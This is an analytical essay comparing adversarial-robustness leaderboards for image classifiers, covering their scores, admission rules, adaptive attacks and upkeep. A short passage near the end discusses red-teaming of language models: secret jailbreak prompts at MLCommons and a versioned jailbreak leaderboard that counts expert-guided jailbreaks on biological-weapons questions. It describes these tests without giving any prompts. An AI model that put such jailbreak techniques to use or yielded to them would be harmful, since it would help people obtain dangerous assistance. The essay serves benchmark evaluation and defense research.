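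PAT's SC of 5823 therefore doesn't show that it is less stable than PGD training on $\ell_2$ noise, which scores 1110. In the 2022 experiments by Dai and colleagues, the PAT network labeled 64.5% of StAdv-warped pictures correctly, while an $\ell_2$-trained network in the continual training paper labeled 0.79% correctly. The architectures differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

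Comparing models within a group is fairer because they all have the same known attacks and difficulty scores. If the same pair of attacks determines every model's SC, a lower SC means a smaller accuracy gap between those two attacks. This is a real difference between the models, but it gives little information about how they perform on the other attacks.

Manifold regularization's SC of 1.75 looks hundreds of times better than the rest, but its knowledge set contains only the condition without an attack. SC therefore compares its clean accuracy only with its accuracy under attacks so weak that a specialist makes almost no additional errors. When Dai and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to 1 point, the SC fell to 0, which they attribute to how few attacks are that close to the clean condition. They chose 3 points partly so that this model would have a value.

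If no attack lies within 1 point, every ratio for this model has a denominator above 1. Its clean accuracy is 72.14%, so its SC then couldn't exceed 72.14 even if it failed completely under the weakest attacks. Its actual SC of 1.75 does mean that it loses at most 5.25 points on attacks within the window, but it doesn't measure losses under stronger attacks.

### Stable but inaccurate models

A low SC can also mean that a model does badly everywhere. A model with 30% accuracy under every attack has an SC of 0, the best possible value, and so does the constant classifier, which has 10% accuracy. Jin and Rinard likewise distinguish stability from robustness in their work on manifold regularization. They call a classifier stable at a picture if no allowed change alters its answer, and robust there if that answer is also correct.

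Training raises SC for a similar reason. Dai and colleagues tracked SC during training on LPIPS, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and union attacks, and it rose in all four cases. They interpret this as a growing drop in robustness from seen to unseen attacks. But an untrained network guesses nearly at random, so it has almost no accuracy to lose. As it learns to resist the training attack, a gap can open even if its accuracy under unseen attacks stays the same or improves more slowly.

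Smaller networks also had lower SCs on average when trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or LPIPS attacks. Adding synthetic training images lowered SC for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ training but made little difference for LPIPS. Whether such a decrease is an improvement depends on the two accuracies behind it. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on the known attack and stays at 20% on the other, the gap between them halves even though the model has only become worse.

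## What the rankings show

In 2023, Dai and colleagues published two rankings of the same 16 models, one by average ratio and one by lowest ratio. No model is in the top three of both.

| Ranking | Training method | Attacks used in training | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Random choice of attack | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | Real | 88.87% | 67.76 |
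| Average, 2nd | TRADES | $\ell_2$ | 1 million synthetic | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | Random choice of attack | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | None | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | PAT with variation regularization | LPIPS | None | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | PAT | LPIPS | None | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularization | None | None | 72.14% | 2.47 |

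The leader in the average ranking reaches about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy, but the worst-case scores are close to zero. A ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.1%, well below the 10% expected from random guessing.

The three worst-case leaders take fourth, fifth and sixth place in the average ranking, so they aren't poor defenses overall. But they have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models, and Dai and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. These three are also the only entries trained without any pixel-norm attack, which could explain their worst-case lead equally well. With 16 models and worst-case scores that all lie between 0 and 3.30, there isn't enough data to tell the two explanations apart.

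A model trained on only one attack type, $\ell_2$ noise, ranked second on average. It finished ahead of four of the five models trained on all three pixel norms, and all six have the same architecture. Its million synthetic images probably explain much of this. The two entries that choose attacks at random isolate the effect of extra images better, because they differ only in those images, which add 4.22 points to the average score. Without the extra images in the random-choice entry, the $\ell_2$ model would rank first on average.

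### Warps are the weakest point

Across all 16 models, average scores are lowest for the two warp attacks, elastic and StAdv. Although these attacks look similar, different models do best on them. The highest elastic score, 38.48, came from a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise with synthetic images, which ranks seventh by average score and never trained on a warp. The highest StAdv score, 50.35, came from PAT, which ranks sixth.

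Even if the leading entry matched both of these records, its ratios on the 40 warp conditions would average only about 44. To reach its overall score of 67.76, it must then average at least 74 on the other 141 conditions. The leading entry therefore does fairly well against noise, color changes and LPIPS attacks taken together, and much worse against warps.

### Model size, training length and extra data

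The leaderboard entries differ in several ways at once, so Dai and colleagues also trained their own ResNets and varied one factor at a time. They compared four network sizes, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, followed ResNet-18 networks through training, and trained others with and without a million synthetic pictures. For these runs they used cheaper attacks on the pixel norms, so the scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. The general effects on CR were:

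| Attacks used in training | Larger network | More training | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS at 0.5 | Average and worst case lower | Average higher, worst case lower | Average higher, worst case similar |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 | Average and worst case lower | Average higher, worst case lower | Average higher, worst case similar |
| $\ell_2$ at 0.5 | Average and worst case lower | Average higher, worst case lower | Average higher, worst case lower |
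| Random choice of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | Average and worst case lower | Average higher, worst case lower | Average and worst case higher |

The result for network size differs most clearly from research on single attacks, where larger networks usually resist the training attack better. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types they have seen. This explanation is plausible for $\ell_\infty$ training, where ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but a lower CR. It is less convincing for LPIPS training, where the larger networks generally had lower clean accuracy too. All sizes used the same learning rates and 100 epochs, which may have suited the small networks better. There were also exceptions by attack type, as larger LPIPS-trained networks tended to have higher worst-case ratios on StAdv and ReColor.

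When Dai and colleagues trained on LPIPS attacks for 200 epochs, robustness to those attacks began to fall after about 100 epochs, a sign of overfitting, but robustness to most other attack types was highest at the end of training. Stopping when robustness to the training attack peaks, a common remedy for overfitting, would therefore sacrifice some robustness to other attacks.

Elastic warps were the exception. The network's worst ratio on them fell during training, and this alone lowered its worst-case score. Dai and colleagues tried to fix this by adding elastic attacks of strength 0.7 to the training and using whichever attack, elastic or LPIPS, gave the higher loss, but the training curves hardly changed. One possible reason is that the LPIPS attack usually gave the higher loss, so the network rarely learned from warped pictures, but they don't report how often it did.

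Synthetic images raised the average score for every kind of training. For LPIPS training, Dai and colleagues also broke down the worst ratio by attack type. It rose for LPIPS, the three pixel norms and both JPEG attacks, which make up 66% of the average score. It didn't rise for elastic warps, and it fell considerably for StAdv and ReColor, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss these losses.

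The LPIPS-trained ResNet-18 that used synthetic images averaged 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call the best score so far. That claim conflicts with their warning about the attacks that use less compute. The pixel norms account for 60 of the 181 conditions, so the lead of 1.38 points would disappear if the ratios on those conditions were about 4 points too high. At a reference accuracy of 50%, that error is only 2 points of accuracy.

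Errors of this size are common. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested five $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 models with both PGD and AutoAttack, and PGD gave accuracies 3.0 to 6.3 points higher. Its PGD attack probably searched more thoroughly than the ten-step version Dai and colleagues used. The score of 69.14 is therefore no reason to think this network would beat the leaderboard's first entry.

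### 706 models under six unfamiliar attacks

Li and colleagues ran 60,700 evaluations on a much larger collection of 706 models. Their benchmark, OODRobustBench, includes 23 *dataset shifts*, which keep the attack the same but change the pictures, for example by using newly collected photographs or adding fog or blur. It also includes six *threat shifts*, which change only the attack and are therefore the only shifts that measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

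The six attacks are the training norm at a higher strength, a different pixel norm, the two LPIPS searches, StAdv and ReColor. Li and colleagues use each at one strength and average the six accuracies, without dividing by the accuracy of specialists. They report results separately for three groups of models:

| Dataset and training attack | Average loss of accuracy under threat shift | Predicted ceiling | Rank correlation among the top ten |
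|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 | 18 points | 52% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ at 0.5 | 42 points | 35% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ at 4/255 | 22 points | 52% | 0.85 |

The last column is calculated here from their published tables. It compares how the ten models most robust to the training attack rank under that attack with how they rank under the six unfamiliar attacks.

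The $\ell_2$-trained models were given harder tests than the $\ell_\infty$-trained models, so their loss of 42 points doesn't prove that $\ell_2$ training generalizes worse. Li and colleagues attacked the $\ell_2$-trained models with $\ell_2$ noise of 1, twice the training limit, and with $\ell_\infty$ noise of 8/255, which can have an $\ell_2$ size of up to 1.74. They attacked the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 models with $\ell_\infty$ noise at one and a half times the training limit and with $\ell_2$ noise of 0.5.

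One of the $\ell_2$-trained models appears to be the network that came second on MultiRobustBench, since the architecture, training method and clean accuracy all match. It labels 78.79% of images correctly under its training attack but averages 33.32% under the six unfamiliar ones. Its MultiRobustBench score is much higher, at 65.44, partly because that score includes many weak attacks and divides each accuracy by that of specialist models.

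### How well one kind of robustness predicts another

Li and colleagues also asked whether robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to the others. They fitted a straight line for each unfamiliar attack and measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line explains. $R^2$ ranges from 0, for no prediction, to 1, for perfect prediction.

The strong correlation reported in the abstract holds for only some of the attacks. For other pixel norms and higher strengths, $R^2$ was above 0.7 in all three groups. Robustness to ReColor was also fairly predictable. The fit was poor for the LPIPS attacks and StAdv. Among $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 models, $R^2$ was close to zero for StAdv and for one of the two LPIPS searches, so such a model's robustness to $\ell_\infty$ noise is almost no help in predicting its robustness to StAdv warps.

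The predicted ceilings come from extending a fitted line to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy under its training attack:

$$\text{ceiling}=100\times\text{slope}+\text{intercept}.$$

For the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 models, the published results imply that accuracy under the unfamiliar attacks rises by about 0.47 points for each point of accuracy under the training attack, with an intercept of about 4.8 points. On this line, a model with perfect accuracy under the training attack would still misclassify nearly half of the images under the unfamiliar attacks.

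A ceiling of this kind describes only current methods. The best model in this group has 70.7% accuracy under the training attack, so the line extends far beyond the data. A few models lie well above the line. One that mixes the outputs of two networks averages 46.7% under the unfamiliar attacks, 9.4 points above the line. Another uses *hypersphere embedding*, which scales the network's internal features to a fixed length. It averages 46.2%, 16.2 points above the line, although it ranks only 70th under the training attack.

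Li and colleagues consider these methods promising but don't explain the results in detail. The results come from gradient-based attacks, so adaptive attacks against the two models would help to rule out gradient masking.

In the same tables, adding synthetic images to the training data of one large CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy against the attack used in training from 57.2% to 66.2%, and its average accuracy against unfamiliar attacks from 29.4% to 33.7%. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that more data improves the average.

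The results on network size agree less well. Li and colleagues compared two wide residual networks, and the larger one, with 267 million parameters instead of 36 million, was 3.5 points more accurate under the training attack and 0.5 points more accurate on average under the unfamiliar attacks. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 did 3.5 points better than ResNet-50 under the unfamiliar attacks. Larger networks thus gained little in this study, whereas they did worse in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. The two studies used different networks, attacks and scores, so it's unclear whether size itself does any harm.

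### Why a strong correlation can go with different rankings

MultiRobustBench's two rankings have different leaders, which seems odd if robustness to one attack predicts robustness to many others. The choice of models explains much of this. Li and colleagues looked for correlations among models trained on the same attack, and 691 of their 706 models were each trained on a single pixel norm. MultiRobustBench compares models with five kinds of training, including training on LPIPS attacks and training without attacks.

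Comparing models across kinds of training can reverse the order completely. Li and colleagues tested PAT with variation regularization, apparently the same network that leads MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking, and an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise:

| Model | $\ell_\infty$ noise at 8/255 | Two unfamiliar pixel-norm attacks | LPIPS, StAdv and ReColor attacks | Average of all six |
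|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
| PAT with variation regularization | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 47.8% |

The ResNet-18 would be 20 points ahead on a leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ noise alone, but it is 20 points behind in the average of the six attacks. The comparison favors PAT, because two of the six attacks limit LPIPS distance and PAT trains on that kind of attack. Li and colleagues make the same point about their results for defenses of this type.

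A wide range of model quality also makes a correlation look stronger. Li and colleagues trained more than 500 of the 706 models themselves, and these are usually weaker than the published ones. A weak model tends to do badly under every attack, which helps produce a linear relationship between scores under different attacks. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 models, the correlation fell considerably for ReColor and the other pixel norm.

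Among the ten best CIFAR-10 models in that group, the rank correlation is only 0.40, about as low as the one Hsiung and colleagues found between AutoAttack and composite attacks. Among the top ten on ImageNet, it is 0.85. The ImageNet models come from only two papers and differ mainly in architecture and size, whereas the CIFAR-10 models come from many papers with different training methods. This suggests that a single-threat ranking is a better guide when its entries share a training method, although ten models per group is too few to be sure.

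The two benchmarks also use different attacks. Pixel norms and ReColor, for which prediction works fairly well, make up 44% of MultiRobustBench's average. Prediction works badly for StAdv and LPIPS. All MultiRobustBench entries do poorly on elastic warps, which OODRobustBench doesn't include. The average ranking can therefore follow pixel-norm robustness fairly closely, while the worst-case ranking depends on an attack that is largely unrelated to it.

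Differences in attack strength widen the gap between the two benchmarks' results. OODRobustBench uses StAdv at 0.05 and $\ell_\infty$ noise up to 12/255, about half of MultiRobustBench's maximum for each. PAT with variation regularization averages 47.8% at OODRobustBench's moderate strengths, but its lowest ratio over MultiRobustBench's full range is 3.30. Both results can be correct because the first is an average over moderate attacks and the second is a minimum that includes the strongest ones.

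### How strength changes the order of recent models

Attack strength can also change the order of models within a single norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) evaluated 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, and under $\ell_0$ attacks, which limit how many values may change but not by how much. They searched for the smallest change that makes each model misclassify each picture, which gives a curve of robust accuracy at every strength instead of a score at one fixed strength.

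The curves of different models often cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the strength of AutoAttack's $\ell_2$ noise, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under $\ell_\infty$ noise, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. One model trained on three norms and another trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise swapped places under $\ell_2$ noise somewhat stronger than RobustBench's limit of 0.5.

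For $\ell_\infty$ noise, most changes in rank seem to happen below the usual limit. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose $\ell_\infty$ curves cross above it, which is too few to move ten models by two places each. Changes at very low strengths make sense because the order there depends almost entirely on clean accuracy. RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ order may therefore hold up better under stronger noise than one would expect from the number of rank changes.

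Scionis and colleagues rank models by a score that covers all strengths, the *Defense Optimality Index* (DOI):

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of model } f}{\text{area under the defense frontier}}.$$

The *defense frontier* is the curve of an imaginary model that resists each picture's attack as well as the best real model does on that picture. A DOI of 1 would mean that one model is the most robust on every picture. Like MultiRobustBench's average, the DOI doesn't require choosing a single attack strength. But it compares models with each other rather than with specialists, so adding one very robust model to the collection can lower the other models' scores.

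It is unclear whether the newest models still have the large gap between average and worst case that Dai and colleagues found in 2023. All four norms in *Adversarial Frontiers* limit changes to pixel values, so the study doesn't separately test warps or color changes, and its 30 models don't include the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that leads RobustBench. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, from 2025, the $\ell_2$-trained network failed almost completely on StAdv warps. This is some evidence that the gap persists, but that network was a baseline trained for the study, and a leading model with far more training data might do better.

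## Who may enter and who runs the attacks

Whether newer models appear to have narrowed the gap between average and worst-case robustness depends on which models a multi-attack leaderboard admits and how strongly they are attacked. MultiRobustBench takes its admission rules from RobustBench, whose organizers wrote them after seeing many defenses that looked robust only because the usual attacks failed.

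### The three restrictions

Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it has nonzero gradients "in general", always gives the same answer for the same image, and runs no optimization loop while classifying. Dai and colleagues focus on models that meet the same conditions. They warn that their results may be inaccurate for other models, because most of their attacks rely on full knowledge of the model.

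The gradient rule excludes defenses such as rounding pixel values before classification, because attacks that don't use gradients are weaker against them and an adaptive attack with BPDA is hard to standardize. The rule probably excludes little of value, since Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone. It also leaves room for borderline cases such as MeanSparse, which is on RobustBench and whose operation has zero gradient only where it discards something.

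The rule against randomness excludes defenses such as shifting or resizing each picture by a random amount before classifying it. The attacker computes a gradient for one random shift, but the model then uses another, so the step may not help. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformations. With 50 draws per step, the attack takes about 50 times as much computation, and Croce and colleagues note that it can still be too weak.

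Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. Suppose a model labels an attacked picture correctly in 70% of runs. An attacker who submits the picture once has a 30% chance of causing an error, but one who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of causing at least one. The score would depend on how many attempts the leaderboard allows. On MultiRobustBench, randomness would also disrupt the binary search over attack strengths.

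The rule against optimization loops mainly affects defenses that *purify* their input by trying to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Such a defense might search an image generator's possible outputs for the picture most similar to the input, then classify that picture instead. If the search takes 200 steps, an attack with 40 steps must run the generator 8,000 times per picture and trace the gradient back through every run. An attacker who ignores the search to save time may follow gradients that have little to do with the model's final classification. According to Croce and colleagues, testers usually need specially designed losses to attack these defenses properly.

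### What the restrictions exclude

Some excluded defenses work. In *randomized smoothing*, a model classifies many noisy copies of a picture and gives the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that small $\ell_2$ changes to the picture are unlikely to alter that answer. Croce and colleagues acknowledge in their package documentation that defenses that break the rules usually only make gradient attacks harder, but that defenses with such guarantees are an exception. They welcome provably robust models but don't clearly exempt them from the rule against randomness.

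Excluding purification matters more for a multi-attack leaderboard than for RobustBench. Adversarial training needs a list of attacks to train on, while purification aims to turn any altered picture back into an ordinary one. A successful purifier could resist noise, warps and color changes without training on any of them. Many purifiers are also random. Those based on diffusion models, for example, usually add noise to the picture and then remove it in steps.

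All 16 models that Dai and colleagues tested in 2023 get their robustness from training. MultiRobustBench therefore compares only training methods. It can't show whether purification generalizes better, and its ranking would omit a purifier even if it were the most general defense available.

Admitting such defenses without a reliable test could be worse, though, because a purifier that merely disrupted the attacks might take first place. Croce and colleagues chose reliable scores over openness to every kind of defense. They recognized that this could bias their leaderboard and promised to lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests existed. In 2021, they also mentioned a possible next step, a separate evaluation for defenses that adapt at test time. The documentation from May 2026 still has all three restrictions.

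### How a model gets onto RobustBench

An entrant needs a *checkpoint*, the file with the model's trained weights, and a publicly available paper that describes the method. The entrant runs Croce and colleagues' software on the model. For the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ table, the software runs AutoAttack on 10,000 test pictures and writes the clean and robust accuracy to a file. The entrant then submits these results through a form in the project's public code repository, where they also name the architecture and any extra training data and give the robust accuracy reported in the paper.

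Including the reported accuracy lets readers spot exaggerated claims. The example file in the documentation describes a network whose developers reported 58% robust accuracy, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.42%.

The organizers, Croce and colleagues, rerun AutoAttack independently of the developers instead of relying on the entrant's result. If an entrant hasn't yet provided the checkpoint, the organizers may temporarily list the entrant's result, marked "unverified", and may remove it later.

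Entrants can publish the checkpoint in the Model Zoo, the project's collection of downloadable models, or send it privately by email. A private model still appears in the ranking, but other researchers can't download it from the project to test it. Publishing the weights therefore makes it easier to correct the model's result later, especially with adaptive attacks that need the exact model.

The process is fairly slow. A sample of seven recent issues in Croce and colleagues' repository, which include questions as well as submissions, took an average of two months to close.

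### When AutoAttack raises a warning

AutoAttack warns the user if a model seems to violate one of the three restrictions. It also warns that the result may be unreliable if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 pictures out of 10,000) after the gradient attacks have run. A random search should rarely find errors that a good gradient search has missed, so even this small difference suggests that the gradients are misleading.

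Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a network that met all three restrictions but had k-Winners-Take-All layers. These layers keep only the largest internal values and set the rest to zero. A small difference in the picture can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump, and the gradient is a poor guide to the output beyond the jump.

Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with Square Attack accounting for more than 10 points of the reduction. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. Even this may be too high, because according to a note on RobustBench, an adaptive attack lowered the robust accuracy of another network with the same kind of layer to 0.16%.

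A comparison with Square Attack can only reveal problems that a random search exposes. In April 2026, the leaderboard showed no warning for the MeanSparse version of the leading network, although a gradient attack that used a smooth substitute for the network's unusual operation lowered its score by 2.18 points. Only two of the 99 entries in the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ table had a warning, and 32 others were marked "unknown". Most of those 32 are older models, which suggests that the organizers did not rerun every old evaluation after introducing the check.

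### Corrections by outside attacks

Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can report it through a separate form. If the attack lowers the model's robust accuracy, Croce and colleagues add the new figure next to the AutoAttack result and rank the model by the lower one. They also run adaptive attacks themselves when they suspect a problem.

For 83 of the 99 entries, the best known accuracy is the same as the AutoAttack figure. The other 16 fall into groups of very different sizes:

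| Entries with a lower best known accuracy | Number | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Developers also ran the MultiTargeted attack | 11 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Mixture of two networks, with an adaptive attack by its developers | 1 | 0.37 |
| MeanSparse networks | 2 | 2.18 and 3.14 |
| Network with a differential-equation component | 1 | 7.08 |
| k-Winners-Take-All network | 1 | 11.10 |

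All four reductions of more than 2 points involve a network with an unusual component. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems accurate enough that further attacks change little, though few of these networks may have faced a serious adaptive attack.

The large corrections can change which entry ranks first. On CIFAR-100, the MeanSparse entry scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, ahead of a network with 42.67%. A stronger outside attack lowered its score to 42.25%, which put it second. The leader's score fell by only 0.01 points under MALT, another outside attack.

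Relying only on outside attacks doesn't work well. RobustML, an earlier site, collected claims about defenses and left the testing entirely to volunteers. Croce and colleagues found that volunteers submitted too few evaluations to keep the site up to date. RobustBench therefore runs a standard test on every model and uses outside attacks as a supplement.

### Entering MultiRobustBench and OODRobustBench

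Dai and colleagues selected and tested 16 existing models as the first entries to MultiRobustBench. The site invites people to contribute new defenses and links to instructions. But neither the paper nor the front page states whether the entrant or the organizers run the attacks on a new model, whether the entrant must share the weights, or how someone can challenge a listed score. The ranking has no separate column for results from adaptive attacks.

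OODRobustBench also started with models that its developers had gathered. Some came directly from RobustBench and others from other public sources, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The rest include more than 500 models that Li and colleagues trained. The OODRobustBench site has a heading inviting contributions, but no admission rules or submission steps comparable to RobustBench's.

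RobustBench clearly allows training on the scored attacks, since each table tests models under the threat model they trained for. MultiRobustBench has no stated ban. Fifteen of its first 16 models trained on at least one scored attack type, and the leaderboard discloses this in its "% Attacks Seen" column instead of disqualifying them. A developer could apparently train on all nine types and still enter, but the model would then be tested with full knowledge of the attacks, so its score would no longer measure robustness to unforeseen ones.

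For models trained on a single norm, OODRobustBench adapts two of its six attacks so that neither matches the training attack. Nothing on the site forbids training on the other four.

### Adding an attack

MultiRobustBench also invites new attacks, and Dai and colleagues planned to add new attack types and stronger versions of existing ones. They do not promise, in the paper or on the site, to retest old entries when attacks are added. Without retesting, old and new scores would not be comparable.

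Suppose someone adds a tenth attack type at 20 strengths, and the leading model averages a ratio of 30 on it. Its overall average falls from 67.76 to

$$\frac{181\times 67.76+20\times 30}{201}=64.0.$$

In a worst-case ranking, adding an attack can only lower a model's score or leave it unchanged. An old entry that was not tested against the new attack would keep its previous score, so it could overtake the leader without being any more robust.

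Retesting all 16 original models would take up to 800,000 rounds of searching, at five rounds for each of 10,000 pictures per model. The organizers would also have to train 60 new reference networks, three for each strength. By contrast, if someone contributes a stronger search for an existing attack type, the organizers need to retest the existing reference networks as well as the models. Otherwise they would divide a model's accuracy under the new search by the reference networks' accuracy under the old, weaker one, and every retested model would look worse than it is.

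RobustBench has a simpler version of this problem. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently does better on many models while using similar compute. That would mean rerunning one attack strength per table, with no reference networks to update. They also considered tables for multiple norms and for attacks unseen in training, but the 2026 submission software still offers only $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and common corruptions.

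### Upkeep

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ table grew from 63 entries in the 2021 paper to 99 in April 2026, but no paper in the 2026 table was published after 2024. Either few developers with strong new results have submitted them, or the organizers have added entries more slowly.

It is unclear how many entries MultiRobustBench has gained since its original 16, or when anyone last changed its repository. Someone appears to have updated the site since the 2023 paper, because the ranking now has a column for PetaFLOPs, a measure of computation, and distinguishes real extra data from synthetic images. The site still describes the same nine attack types at 20 strengths, without the planned additions.

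| | RobustBench | MultiRobustBench | OODRobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and common corruptions, in separate tables | Nine attack types at 20 strengths | Six unfamiliar attacks, plus 23 dataset shifts |
| Score | Lowest known robust accuracy; average accuracy for corruptions | Average or lowest competitiveness ratio | Average robust accuracy under each group of shifts |
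| Admission | Three restrictions, a public paper and a checkpoint | The same three restrictions; other requirements unclear | Models gathered or trained by the developers; rules for new entries unclear |
| Who evaluates | The entrant, then the organizers | The organizers for the first 16; unclear for later entries | The developers for the first 706; unclear for later entries |
| Adaptive attacks | Anyone may submit them, and the lowest result sets the rank | No stated procedure or separate column | No stated procedure |
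| Last update | Exact date unclear; newest papers in the main table are from 2024 | Date unclear; some changes since 2023 | Date unclear; paper published in 2024 |

### Adaptive attacks against nine attack types

Using nine attack types gives a defense more searches to mislead. If each search had a 10% chance of failing badly on a given model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one failed would be 61%. In practice the failures aren't independent, since misleading gradients can defeat several attacks at once. But a defense can also interfere with only one type, for example by making the network's output change erratically when pixels move but not when their colors change.

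MultiRobustBench is also less likely than RobustBench to reveal such a failure, because its evaluation doesn't include Square Attack and so can't produce the kind of warning that k-Winners-Take-All would now trigger.

An adaptive attack could change the scores a lot. PAT has the best average ratio on StAdv warps, 50.35. If an adaptive attack broke it completely at all 20 StAdv strengths, its overall average would fall by about 5.6 points and its worst-case score would drop from 3.04 to 0. There is no evidence that PAT is this fragile, but a single 20-step search is weak evidence that it isn't.

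Manifold regularization, third in the worst-case ranking, gives a more concrete reason for caution. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 from a March 2020 paper that appears to be an earlier version of Jin and Rinard's work, with almost the same title. That network classifies 90.84% of clean images correctly but only 1.35% after AutoAttack. The MultiRobustBench entry has a clean accuracy of 72.14%, so it is a different network and may be much more robust. It would still be worth running the full AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on it before treating its rank as evidence of general robustness.

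Testing this thoroughly takes much more work on MultiRobustBench than on RobustBench, where a tester needs to break a model at only one strength of one attack type. Repeating the 30 random starts from the k-Winners-Take-All test in each of MultiRobustBench's 45 search rounds would take up to 1,350 searches per picture. Someone would also have to design new random searches for several attack types, since Square Attack changes pixel values directly and can't be used to search over warps or color rules.

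The expert work doesn't always increase ninefold. If a single component causes the misleading gradients, replacing it with a smooth substitute can help every gradient attack, because this changes the model rather than the attack. But Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier had no such component, and for a model like that, testers may have to look for failures in each attack type separately.

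## Leaderboards with hidden, changing or human attackers

Most robustness leaderboards publish their attacks before developers submit models, so a developer can tune a defense to the list. An attacker who studies that defense may find a weakness that no listed attack exploits. A longer list doesn't solve this problem, as a dispute over a defense called Sabre shows. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke Sabre after fixing one line of its code. Sabre's developers replied that their evaluation was adaptive because they had run a fixed set of attacks and reported the worst result. The paper rejects this definition because an adaptive attack must target the details of a particular defense. It adds that hundreds of published defenses already resist some fixed set of attacks.

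Organizers can make it harder to tune defenses to a leaderboard's attacks by keeping the attacks secret, adding new ones over time, letting people attack each entry live, or scoring how quickly a defense adapts to a previously unseen attack.

### Secret attacks

If MultiRobustBench had kept its StAdv attack secret, no developer could have trained on it or picked the best of ten networks by testing them against it. Secrecy enforces a limit on what defenders know about the attacks, whereas the "% Attacks Seen" column only reports it. Organizers can also run the same secret attacks on every model for years, which keeps old and new entries comparable.

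Each published score reveals something about the hidden attacks, so a developer could tune a defense to them by submitting many versions. To prevent this, the organizers have to limit submissions or publish only coarse grades. Developers can also guess what a hidden set contains. Someone who expects a warp but doesn't know which one might train on many kinds. This is less of a problem, since it is close to the general preparation that a multi-attack leaderboard should encourage.

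The main drawback of secret attacks is that outsiders can't check them. Anyone can rerun a public attack and notice that it uses too few steps or contains a bug, but a weak secret attack could make models look robust for years.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, hides only part of its test of *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a language model to fulfill a harmful request it would normally refuse. The attack techniques are widely known, but MLCommons doesn't publish the exact prompts. This stops developers from blocking those prompts word for word, though they can still train against the techniques. The prompts are harder to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every prompt during the first test. The organizers then have to replace the prompts from time to time, which makes old and new scores less comparable.

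### Attacks added over time

Adding attacks over time keeps developers from optimizing for the same list indefinitely and lets the leaderboard test for newly discovered weaknesses. But each added attack requires retesting, which on MultiRobustBench includes training new reference networks.

When a leaderboard's attacks change, version numbers show which scores can be compared. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, ranks language models by their resistance to jailbreaks. The team calls its standard Version 1.0 and plans to revise it as attacks and defenses develop. Because the team ran the same jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and its predecessor Grok 4.3, it could show that progress was uneven. The number of expert-guided jailbreaks that worked reliably on biological weapons questions fell from ten to zero, while the numbers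 in the other four areas stayed similar or rose.

If a company withdraws an old model before Version 2.0 appears, nobody can test that model on the new attacks. Organizers of image leaderboards can avoid this by requiring entrants to submit their trained weights.

Retesting still doesn't make old and new entries fully comparable. Suppose the organizers add a warp attack in 2025. A 2024 model was built without knowledge of this attack, but a 2026 model could have been trained on it. To separate the two cases, a leaderboard could record when each attack and entry was added, and report a second score that covers only attacks newer than the model. The newest models would have few results in this second score. Models would also be tested on different attacks, a problem that dividing by reference accuracy would reduce but not remove.

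### People attacking live

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no list of attacks. Defenders would submit models that tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture in which people would clearly see a bird or a bicycle, even if it wasn't a slightly altered version of an existing picture.

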